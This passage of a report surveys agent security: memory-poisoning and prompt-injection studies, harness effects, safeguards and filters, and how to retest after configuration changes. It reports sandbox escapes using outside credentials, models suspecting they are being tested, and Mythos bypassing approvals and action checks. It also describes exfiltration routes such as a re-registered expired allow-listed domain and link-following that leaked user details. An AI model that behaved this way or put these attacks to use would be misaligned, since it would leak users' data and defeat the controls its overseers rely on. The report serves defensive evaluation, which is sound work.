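In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when harmful text is already in memory. They created a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three instructions in its files: expose a private key, install an outdated package with known flaws, or recommend a particular credit card. They ran each model ten times per instruction, in its own developer's harness.

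| Model and harness | Average success of the planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 60.0% |

The averages hide large differences between the instructions. Opus 4.7 never exposed the key or recommended the card, but it installed the package in nine of ten trials. GPT-5.5 recommended the card every time.

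A model can also recognise an attack and still leave it in place. In longer tests with a repeated attack, the planted text survived in 96.7% of Opus 4.7's runs. The model sometimes reported a suspicious rule and asked whether to delete it. Such caution about editing a user's files is reasonable, but if the user later switches to a cheaper model, that model may follow the rule.

Researchers disagree about how easily outside text gets into memory. Gadgil and colleagues tried this informally and found it difficult. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, designed an attack to do it and got instructions stored in 73.7% of attempts on OpenClaw and 66.9% on Claude Code. In later sessions, they report success rates of 55.5% and 81.7%. The Claude Code rate is higher than its storage rate, so these rates presumably count only runs in which the instructions had been stored.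 If so, roughly 41% and 55% of all attempts succeeded at both stages. The extra effort Huang and colleagues put into their attack probably explains much of the disagreement.

Commercial assistants are vulnerable too. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that 24 of 25 attempts to plant a chosen memory succeeded on each of ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a broader test, memories meant to change an assistant's answers did so in 41.0–73.9% of cases, depending on the model, when the later request was on a related topic, but in at most 1.0% when it was not. An evaluator who tests a poisoned system with unrelated tasks could therefore easily miss the poisoning.

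Vulnerability also depends on the choice of memory system. *MemoryDojo* compares five systems on 155 task sequences, each containing one poisoned tool result. All five were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Adapting the poisoned text to a particular memory system raised the attack's success rate by between about 2% and 31%.

### The same model in different harnesses

Three of these studies ran one model in several harnesses:

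| Attack | Model | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% (Claude Code) | 50.3% (Codex) |
| Malicious skill | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% (Codex) | 34.2% (Claude Code) |
| Changed tool description, extra call made | GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% (OpenCode) | 99% (Claude Code) |
| Changed tool code | GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% (all seven) | 100% (all seven) |
| False claim in the conversation | GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% (OpenClaw) | 92.8% (AutoGen) |
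| False record in long-term memory | GPT-4o-mini | 45.1% (OpenClaw) | 49.3% (LangGraph) |

The harness matters most when the attack depends on the model's response to text. GLM-5.1's 16.8-point gap between Codex and Claude Code is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences in capability don't explain it either, since the model completed 36.1% of the tasks in Codex and 37.4% in Claude Code. For MiniMax-M2.7, the two harnesses differed by one case out of 155.

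With GLM-5.1, Claude Code did better than Codex against malicious skills. But when GLM-5.3-Flash ran in Claude Code, it almost always made the extra call specified in the altered description. The same model never made the call when given the same description in OpenCode. Kan and colleagues suggest that the harnesses' own prompts may affect whether the model treats the added text as part of normal procedure. An operator therefore can't infer from one kind of attack how a harness will handle another.

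A low attack rate can also reflect poor memory. OpenClaw repeated the fewest false claims from the conversation, but it answered only 61.3% of questions correctly with clean information, compared with 87.5–90.7% for the other three harnesses. The long-term memory rates are similar partly because Lazer and colleagues gave all four harnesses the same search index, which retrieved the false records equally often.

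### Flaws and attacks in real products

Attackers have already used skills to make lasting changes to agents' memory files. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on one such campaign, which spread malicious skills through ClawHub, a skill registry. They also cite a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory across every project and survived a restart. Anthropic has since blocked that route.

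Most of the other documented cases are flaws that researchers found and reported, so they show only that theft was possible. Willison's weblog collects many of them under *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. In September 2025, Noma Security found that text entered in a public sales form could make Salesforce's AI agent leak the email addresses of potential customers. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of them had expired. The researchers registered it and received the data. Salesforce corrected the list and restricted the agent's outgoing links to trusted addresses.

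A similar flaw affected Claude's chat product in 2026. Its web tool was meant to open only addresses from the user or a search, but it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul showed that the model's choice of links could reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the ability to follow such links. In both products the developer had tried to close the outgoing channel but overlooked a way around the restriction, so an operator applying the rule of two needs to test that a channel is closed.

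### Separating instructions from data

Training and filters can make a model less likely to follow injected instructions, but tests with fixed attacks tend to exaggerate how well these defences work. In the 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second* (summarised in Willison's newsletter), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and adjusted their methods after each failure. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

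More recent results are much better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in July 2026, and none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in a mode that checks actions automatically. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But they came from only 72 scenarios, and if attempts at the same scenario tend to fail together, the limit is closer to 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that the mode could stop a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the project. The results on tool updates support that concern, because the harmful step can happen in code that the model never reads.

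Another approach is to limit what successful injections can do. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests. Injected text can still make an answer wrong, but the restrictions leave fewer ways to send private data to an attacker. They also remove some useful functions, and OpenAI recommends the mode mainly for people at higher risk.

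CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, separates instructions from data more directly. One model turns the user's request into a program before any untrusted text arrives, and a second model, without tools, reads that text. An email can then supply a flight number but cannot add a step to the program. Willison considers it a rare sign of progress on prompt injection. The design makes the assistant less flexible, however, and it would struggle with a request such as "do what Anna's email asks", because the steps are in the email.

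Adding safety rules to the harness has had mixed results. Jin and colleagues found that fewer attacks on Codex succeeded when it had written rules about which skill instructions to trust, but it also completed fewer tasks. Automatic blocks in Claude Code stopped several risky tool calls but did not lower the overall attack rate.

Memory needs different protection, because a false statement can do harm without containing an instruction. If an email falsely states that the company's travel agency has a new payment address, a filter that looks for commands may miss it. Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection gave incomplete protection for this reason. Huang and colleagues found that a warning in the prompt often kept malicious text out of memory but gave little protection once the text was there. An operator who adds such a warning to a system already in use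 would therefore also need to search its memory for text from untrusted sources.

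## Safeguards as replaceable parts

A safeguard lowers risk without changing the model's underlying ability. When an operator removes one, the system can do more, even though the model is the same. A developer can therefore offer one model in versions with different safeguards. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards in Fable.

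### Five kinds of safeguard

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Inside the weights | Anyone who can retrain the model |
| Filter | On text entering or leaving the model | Whoever runs the system |
| Action check | Between a proposed tool call and its execution | The operator, and sometimes the user |
| Human approval | At the same point, with a person deciding | The operator, and sometimes the user |
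| Access limit | Before a customer can use the model at all | The developer, as long as it controls the weights |

Trained refusals are part of the model rather than a separate component. They remain wherever the weights are used, although Pan and colleagues found that they can weaken when an operator adds tools. A filter is a separate program that can block a request even if the model would have complied, but it protects only the systems that include it. Action checks and approvals can stop a payment or a deletion, but they don't prevent the model from giving an answer that is itself dangerous.

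Developers usually combine several kinds of safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes trained refusals, searches for patterns of misuse after the fact, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect harmful requests or outputs and block the response. If three safeguards each missed 10% of harmful requests and failed independently, together they would miss 0.1%. Real safeguards probably miss more, because a request that gets past one is more likely to get past the others.

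### One model as Fable and Mythos

Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). It also blocks most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In most Claude applications, a less capable model answers instead. Claude Opus 4.8 takes the cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 takes the biology ones, so a single Fable session can involve three models. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, notes that developers using the programming interface have to set up this handover themselves.

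Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, but it still has safeguards. When Anthropic announced the previous version in *Made with Fable 5.1*, it said that life scientists would get safeguards suited to professional research and that all other safeguards would stay in place. Some companies can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and limits what they can do with the model.

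### What the filters cost ordinary users

Filters inevitably block some harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to trigger on requests that were probably benign, with a much larger "safety margin" than in any earlier launch. A hypothetical example shows how many more harmless requests a wider margin can block. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop about 10,000 harmless requests. Widening the margin so that the filter catches 99 but wrongly blocks 3% would stop nine more harmful requests and about 20,000 more harmless ones. That could still be worthwhile if each harmful request might lead to a serious cyberattack.

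When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). The rate varies widely between users, since a novelist might never trigger a filter and a biologist might do so all day. Anthropic has since made the filters more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer handovers on biology requests after an August update. Fable 5.1 then cut cybersecurity interventions by around 60% per session in Claude Code, and early tests of Fable 5.2 showed a further drop of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks. If those two measurements are comparable, about 16% of the original cybersecurity interventions remain.

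The loss also appears in benchmark scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the same model scored 55.8% as Fable 5.1 and 60.9% as Mythos 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity filters that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic had put the standard error on that test at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model in September, so the 0.7-point gap could easily be chance. The two benchmarks also differ too much to show whether the loss has shrunk.

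Users can mistake a change of filter for a change of model. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, many users thought it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

This confusion is worse when the developer hides the safeguard. Anthropic gave Fable 5 some invisible safeguards at launch, then apologised for them in a statement that Willison quotes. The company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. But users cannot tell why an answer is poor, and an evaluator may attribute the safeguard's effect to the model.

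### Testing the filters

Testing a model without its filters cannot show whether the filters work. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 before release, so their results are relevant to both versions. The most detailed published evidence on the robustness of Fable's filters concerns earlier versions.

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran internal attacks and an outside bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran its own attacks, commissioned two outside organisations and added automated tests by the security company Gray Swan. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2's safeguards as equally robust, although they block 55% fewer requests overall. The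 drop could come from better precision, weaker protection, or both. Telling these apart would require running a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through both versions.

Fable 5's first month shows how hard it is to interpret a safeguard failure. Three days after its launch, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had reported a way past the filters. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone and restored access on 1 July.

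Anthropic argues that this was a minor bypass. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concludes that the researchers had reached only the safety margin, not the dangerous abilities behind it. It has an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the comparison. It also changed its filters in line with this argument, and since September Fable 5.1 has let users look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them.

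The episode also led Anthropic to propose four criteria for rating a jailbreak: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. These measure danger better than a count of bypasses, since a hundred minor bypasses could matter less than a single universal one.

### The argument for releasing a filtered model

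In the spring of 2026, Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release of a model in this class. Less than three months later it released Fable 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out. The model had not become less dangerous. A spokesperson told Semafor, in *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*, that the difference between Fable and Mythos was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow". The argument for release runs roughly as follows:

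1. Without safeguards, the model could give an attacker serious help.
2. With them, the system blocks that help or passes the request to a weaker model.
3. The public can use only the system with safeguards.
4. Releasing the system therefore adds little risk, even though the bare model is dangerous.

The conclusion holds only if the safeguards stay in place and work in every configuration, and nobody else can run the model without them.

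Developers partly control whether safeguards stay in place. Anthropic added a classifier in July, then narrowed its biology filters in August and its cybersecurity filters in September. Each change may have been an improvement, but tests of the old filters could not show that the new ones worked.

The argument for releasing Fable depends on its filters, so it doesn't cover customers who are allowed to switch filters off. An approved security company using Mythos can do work that Fable blocks. To justify giving that company Mythos, Anthropic needs a separate argument about who the customer is, how well it protects its accounts and which safeguards remain. Such an argument can be good. Mozilla, for example, has used successive Claude models to find bugs in its Firefox browser, and a filter that blocked this work would leave more flaws for attackers to exploit.

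The premise that safeguards work in every configuration is also doubtful. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, but some companies cannot accept this. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a newer system, instead runs automated monitoring on records in the customer's own infrastructure. While it is in private beta, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without any data retention. Those customers lack a safeguard that other Fable users have, although the model and its name are the same.

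Filters against misuse also do little about harmful actions that the user never requested. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model, and most of the tasks required escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The result is encouraging, but Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than earlier models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

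### Stolen and published weights

Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5.2 could run the model without its filters, monitoring or access limits. The model would still have its trained refusals, but these might not last. The "uncensored" models in Yu and colleagues' study show that people with access to the weights can remove them. Relying on filters assumes that nobody else can run the bare model, so it depends partly on protecting the weights.

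Besides theft, a developer can lose control of a model's abilities through distillation, in which another developer trains a new model on the original's outputs. The new model can acquire some of the abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic reports that this happens on an industrial scale, and that techniques now used in Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. If distillers could make up the shortfall with more accounts, they would need 10 to 100 times as many. The techniques make copying more expensive but don't rule it out.

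When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the bare model, and each operator decides whether to attach any filters. The safety argument then has to rest on the model itself. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights. A model trained without such material may still have considerable hacking ability, because finding and exploiting flaws also depends on general programming skill.

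The two approaches fail in different ways. Switching off a filter cannot restore K3.1 Pro's missing knowledge, but the restriction also affects people who defend networks, and Moonshot cannot give approved users a fuller version of the same weights. Moonshot also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 within hours and add a classifier within weeks because it ran the model on infrastructure it controlled.

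A developer can use both approaches. While training the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited its gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models. Anthropic reports that the model is about as good at these skills as Opus 5.5. Because the limit is in the shared weights, approval for Mythos does not remove it.

The case for release also depends on what users would have had otherwise. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that without filters the public would have received Opus, not Mythos. For a user, having 5% of requests sent to Opus is better than having only Opus. This answers complaints about blocked requests well, but it doesn't show that the release is safe, because keeping everyone on Opus would have avoided the risk of a serious jailbreak.

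### Safeguards that move the risk

A safeguard can reduce one risk and increase another. Fable's handover sends dangerous requests to a fallback model instead of the most capable one, but the fallback model may be easier to attack. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. To tell whether the handover made the system less secure overall, an evaluator would need to know how often the same attacks succeeded without it.

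Frequent blocking can also drive users elsewhere. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, a stricter filter on Claude could increase the total risk. Monitoring also involves a trade-off. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives customers more privacy but by default leaves any human review to them, so an organisation misusing the model might be reviewing itself.

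Approval requests can become less effective when there are too many. Suppose the travel assistant asks for approval only before payments and outgoing messages, which account for 60% of its harmful actions. The employee sees five requests a day and rejects 90% of the harmful ones, so approval stops 54% of all harmful actions (0.6 × 0.9). The operator then requires approval for every tool call. The employee now sees 200 requests a day, mostly for harmless searches, and approves them almost automatically. If the employee rejects only 30% of the harmful requests, approval stops only 30% of harmful actions. With these invented figures, the new rule improves safety only if the employee rejects more than 54% of harmful requests.

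The stricter rule would also let through 70% of harmful payments and messages, up from 10%, and 70% of other harmful actions, down from 100%. If a mistaken payment does far more harm than a mistaken search, the overall percentages understate the rule's damage. A tired employee might also choose an "always allow" setting, which would give the assistant more freedom than it had under the original rule.

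Automatic checks can take over some of this work, leaving people to review only unusual or expensive actions, but they can also fail. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass both approvals and the classifiers that check actions in Claude Code's automatic mode. An operator can measure how carefully people read approval requests by occasionally inserting a harmless test action that they should reject, then comparing the rejection rates on quiet and busy days.

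## What must be tested again after a change

Suppose the travel assistant's operator has test results and a year of logs, and then tightens the rule for approving payments. Repeating every test would be slow, but relying on all the old results could be dangerous. The operator needs to know which evidence about the old configuration still holds for the new one.

An earlier test result still holds if the change could not have affected it. The new payment rule doesn't affect how accurately the assistant reads a timetable, so the old accuracy score still holds. The figure for completed bookings must be measured again, because some bookings will now fail or wait for approval. When a change alters the model's context, the operator can rarely be confident that an old result still holds, because any part of the output might change.

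### Deployed-configuration and best-case tests

Whether a result still holds also depends on what the test is meant to estimate. A deployed-configuration test estimates how a system will behave for its users, so it uses the exact model, harness, tools, permissions and safeguards that they will have. A best-case test estimates the most that anyone could get from the model, which may involve switching off safeguards, raising the token budget and trying several harnesses.

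*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the European Union, gives different advice for each purpose. To predict performance in real use, evaluators should copy the conditions of that use as closely as is practical. To find the upper limit of what the model can do, they may need to revise the prompts repeatedly so that it refuses less and understands the task better.

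Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two possible aims of best-case testing. The test can put an upper bound on what a person could achieve by adding a harness or fine-tuning the model, or on what the model might do if some input in ordinary use unlocked dangerous behaviour.

Testing a model in a strong configuration can also cover many weaker ones. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a command line, a strong harness and 50 million tokens, and it never completes a certain dangerous task. An operator who gives the same model fewer tools and a smaller budget probably doesn't need to repeat that test. But the result wouldn't cover a newer model, a larger budget than the one tested, or the addition of a specialised tool.

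Even a careful best-case test can underestimate what a system can do. Starace notes that METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, because better elicitation can make a very large difference. According to AISI, elicitation methods also transfer poorly between models and tasks, so the harness that worked best with one model may not suit its replacement.

A best-case test gives little evidence of how often the finished product refuses harmful requests, and none of which files its credentials can delete. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) recommends that every safety claim specify the deployed configurations it applies to. In the paper's experiment with three models and four harnesses, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.7 to the top score on one measure but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. The experiment had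 only 180 cases, or 15 per combination if they were split evenly, so it could have missed a moderate effect on GPT-4o.

### Replaying old logs

Logs are often the easiest evidence to get about a change, because the operator already has them. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out what an operator can learn from logs before the change takes effect. In its main example, a second model, the monitor, scores the risk of each action an agent proposes, and a gate acts on the score. The change replaces a gate that lets every action through with one that blocks any action scoring above 0.94.

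In one invented run, the four actions score 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The new gate would allow the first two, so the log shows what would have happened up to that point. It would block the third, which is where the old and new systems first differ. Three questions remain:

- **How should the operator count a stopped run?** If the gate ends the run, the fourth action never happens. No old run ended this way, so the operator has to choose a rule. Zhao and colleagues count the task as failed, keep any harm and cost so far, and add no later harm.
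- **Would the gate have prevented the harm?** Harm from the second action would still occur, but harm from the fourth would not. If the log records only that the run caused harm at some point, the operator can't tell which happened.
- **What if the agent can try again?** The old agent never had an action refused, so its log contains no evidence of what it would do next. The operator needs a new run or has to consider every possible outcome.

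The full method has five steps:

1. State the change, the rule for counting stopped runs, and the harm and success rates that would justify approval.
2. Apply the old and new gates to the recorded inputs of each run until their decisions differ. This doesn't require running the agent.
3. Keep the recorded outcome if the gates never differ. If the new gate would end the run, use the rule for stopped runs.
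4. For runs that would continue differently, find logged cases that cover the new situation, restart the agent from a saved copy of its state, or calculate a range from the best and worst possible outcomes.
5. Approve or reject the change, allowing for sampling error and imperfect restarts, or identify the evidence still missing.

For the probability of harm, the calculation is

P_new(harm) = P_old(harm, gates agree) + P_old(harm before a stop) + P_new(harm, run continues differently).

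The operator can calculate the first two terms from a sufficiently detailed log, but usually needs new runs to estimate the third.

The method has two main assumptions. The first is that nothing else changes, including the model, the tools, the users and the software that runs the model. A supplier that redirects a model name to newer weights would violate this assumption. The second is that the agent doesn't anticipate the change. When Zhao and colleagues announced the gate in the prompt, it stopped 181 of 400 runs (45%), about 7 percentage points more than the same gate without an announcement. Replaying logs from before the announcement would have underestimated the number of stops.

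### What the sandbox experiment found

To test the method, the researchers logged 7,200 runs of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model working at a command line in an isolated environment. They counted any violation of the environment's safety policy as harm. They then considered two gates that refuse risky actions but let the agent try again. Without a gate, harm occurred in about 34% of runs. To be approved, a gate had to keep harm at or below 25% and task success at or above 37%, with 95% confidence in each limit.

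| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate would act | 14% | 41% |
| Possible harm rate from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Estimate after restarting blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to calculate the rate of harm with gate 2, because 2,837 of the 7,200 runs would have continued after a refusal, and the log couldn't show how they would have ended. The gate would never have acted in 4,271 runs, 387 of which caused harm. Another 23 runs caused harm before the gate would have blocked their last step. If all 2,837 continuing runs had also ended in harm, the total would have been 3,247 runs, or 45.1%. When the researchers restarted them from saved states, 730 ended in harm, which gives a total of 1,140 runs, or 15.8%.

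Live runs showed that gate 1 should fail. The shortcut of treating every refusal as the end of the run would have wrongly passed it, with a harm rate of 24.5%, just under the limit.

The restarts used 15% of the agent calls needed to test both gates on all 7,200 tasks, and half as many calls as a smaller live test designed afterwards to reach both decisions at least 90% of the time. These figures exclude the 102,779 calls used to collect the log. The log and restarts together took about twice as many calls as the smaller live test, so an operator without suitable logs would do better to test live in a safe environment.

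Poor logs also make the method less useful. For a gate that ends runs, a log of 300 runs with harm recorded at each step supported an upper limit of 6.4% on the harm rate. When the log left out the timing of harm, the limit rose to 15.9%. More runs would not recover the missing information, so before planning a change, the operator has to decide what to record.

### Where replay stops working

Replaying logs works best for testing a gate stricter than the one that produced them. The logs don't record what blocked actions would have done, so they are much less useful for testing a looser gate.

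Replacing the model makes the old runs even less informative. The original model reproduced all 99 logged runs, but only two after a change to the low-level software alone and one after a change to the numerical precision alone. A newer model reproduced none. When outputs differ, the operator can no longer use replay to show that the risk is unchanged, although the difference doesn't prove that the risk has changed.

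Counting stopped runs as harmless can also understate harm. In one log of 1,000 runs, a gate would have stopped 372 before any harm occurred, leaving an overall harm rate of 3.9%. If 16% of those stopped runs later led to harm, perhaps because users finished the job by a riskier route, the rate would be about 10%. The experiment didn't test how often this happens.

Restarting an agent is harder when its work affects the outside world. Zhao and colleagues checked that they had restored the files, but for a travel assistant, restoring files would not bring back old fares or unsend an email. They tested agents that weren't trying to evade oversight, using models from one family, in two settings (a command line and a simulated airline).

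Tests of separate agents may not carry over to a combined system either. In another experiment, a second agent caused harm in 11.5% of runs when it continued the first agent's work and in 17.8% when it started with a clean workspace, so the separate test overstated its risk. But both agents broke the policy in 8.5% of the combined runs, about four times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Multiplying the agents' separate rates would therefore have greatly underestimated the chance of both failing.

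### Reusing a benchmark score

When an operator has no useful logs, a published score may be the only evidence about a model. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely two harnesses would agree on which models are better, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates ranged from 0.151 for web browsing (Online-Mind2Web) to 0.852 for reproducing research (CORE-Bench Hard). The measure has the form

agreement = V_shared / (V_shared + V_specific),

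where V_shared is the variation between models that both harnesses would show, and V_specific is the variation that depends on the harness or on chance. V_specific was about 5.6 times V_shared on Online-Mind2Web, but only about a sixth of it on CORE-Bench Hard.

An operator moving to a new harness could therefore use an old CORE-Bench Hard ranking to make a first guess about which model to choose, but an old Online-Mind2Web ranking would be much less useful. Both estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 0.631 to 0.947 even for CORE-Bench Hard.

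Scores can change with the harness even when rankings largely agree. If a new harness raised every model's score by 20 points, the ranking would stay the same, but a model could exceed a safety limit. Hardy and colleagues found that numerical scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. A claim that a system completes fewer than 10% of dangerous tasks therefore needs to be tested again after a change of harness, even if the ranking is likely to hold.

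Results on individual tasks can also change even if the overall score stays the same. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks depends more on the harness than on the model. After a change, the travel assistant might successfully handle more hotel bookings but fewer cancellations, with no change in its overall score. The operator should therefore compare results task by task.

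Some benchmark scores depend almost entirely on the harness, not the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examines a data-collection test in which the harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script without a language model scored 96.8. When the researchers gave those jobs to the models and compared the submitted data with the correct data, scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B. An operator who moved the same jobs from a product's harness to its model could turn a system with an excellent record into one that always fails.

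### Records that reveal a change

An operator needs to know what changed to decide what to retest. The International Network recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, and settings such as prompts and reasoning effort. Evaluators should also record whether safeguards were on. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example by limiting its context or storing its weights at lower precision.

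Recording a component's version helps only if the operator can keep using that version. A pinned version stays the same until the operator updates it, but the model behind a general name, or a plug-in that updates automatically, can change between two tests. The operator can record the harness's settings on a harness card.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a similar record for authority. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, to include an agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and logging. The paper calls changes in what an agent can or may do "authority drift", which can happen while the agent's model and code stay the same. A program compares the records of two versions and flags changes such as a new tool that can delete data, wider credentials or disabled logging.

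The researchers made 33 such changes to the records of 13 open-source agents, and the program identified every one. This is good evidence that the comparison works, but it doesn't show that operators would record real changes accurately. For example, if PocketOS had listed only the intended use of its access token, which was managing web domains, the record might have looked harmless. An operator has to check what each credential actually permits.

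The study also found that the agents' records were weak for investigating accidents. Average auditability scores, which cover features such as logging and tamper resistance, ranged from 21.0 to 34.6 out of 100 across agent types. Many of these agents would therefore also be hard to assess by replay. The overall risk labels were less dependable than the lists of changes, because two scoring formulas gave the same label to only 46% of agents.

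### Minimum tests for common changes

The standard set in the table below is a fixed collection of tests that the operator can rerun. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building one from core tasks, past failures and tests of facts, policy, privacy and bias. The set would run automatically after a change to the model version, prompt template or retrieval method, or after a major update to the documents. For an agent, it should also include harmful requests, similar harmless ones and prompt injections.

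E marks an effect with published evidence, D marks an effect that follows from the definition, and J marks a judgement. A dash means a direct effect is unlikely. The minimum tests in every row are judgements.

| Change | Capability | Propensity | Authority | Exposure | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | E | E | – | – | Run the standard set |
| New model version | E | E | – | – | Run the standard set and new best-case tests of dangerous abilities |
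| New harness, same tools | E | E | J | J | Run the standard set in the new harness and compare permission settings |
| Larger token budget | E | J | – | J | Run the hardest tasks, including dangerous ones, at the new limit |
| Web search added | E | E | J | D | Repeat refusal and injection tests with search on, and check whether private data can leave |
| Plug-in code updated, same description | J | J | – | E | Review the exact code and run it in isolation before approval |
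| Lasting memory added | J | E | – | E | Plant false text in one session, then test related tasks in later sessions |
| New approval gate with retries | J | E | D | – | Replay suitable logs and restart the runs that the gate would block |
| Test credential replaced by a production one | J | J | D | J | List everything it can reach, try forbidden actions on a copy, and restore a backup |

After a switch to a production credential, the model itself needs the least testing, because an old refusal score is still useful evidence if the tool specifications and prompts stay the same. Everything around the model needs the most careful testing, because live data may include text from outsiders that the test data lacked, so the system's exposure may change.

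A new model version doesn't directly change authority, because the credentials are the same. But a more capable model may find an access token that the old one missed, as the PocketOS accident suggests. The operator should therefore search for stray credentials before the upgrade.

Operators often make several changes together. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends testing a new model with the old prompts first, then changing the prompts and testing again. This makes it easier to find the cause of a problem, but the final combination still needs its own test. *Beneath the Surface* found that changes that do badly alone can work well together, so operators shouldn't reject them based on their separate results.

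### The cost of testing every configuration

Ten optional plug-ins can form 1,024 combinations. An operator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 90%, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 430 runs of each version. At an assumed $1.50 per run, testing every combination would cost about $660,000, while testing one new configuration against existing baseline results would cost about $645. Detecting a fall from 95% to 75% would take only about 50 runs of each version.

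The simplest way to save money is to offer fewer combinations. If the operator supports only four sets of plug-ins, it can test all four properly and require approval for anything else. This would make the product less flexible, but customers wouldn't run untested configurations.

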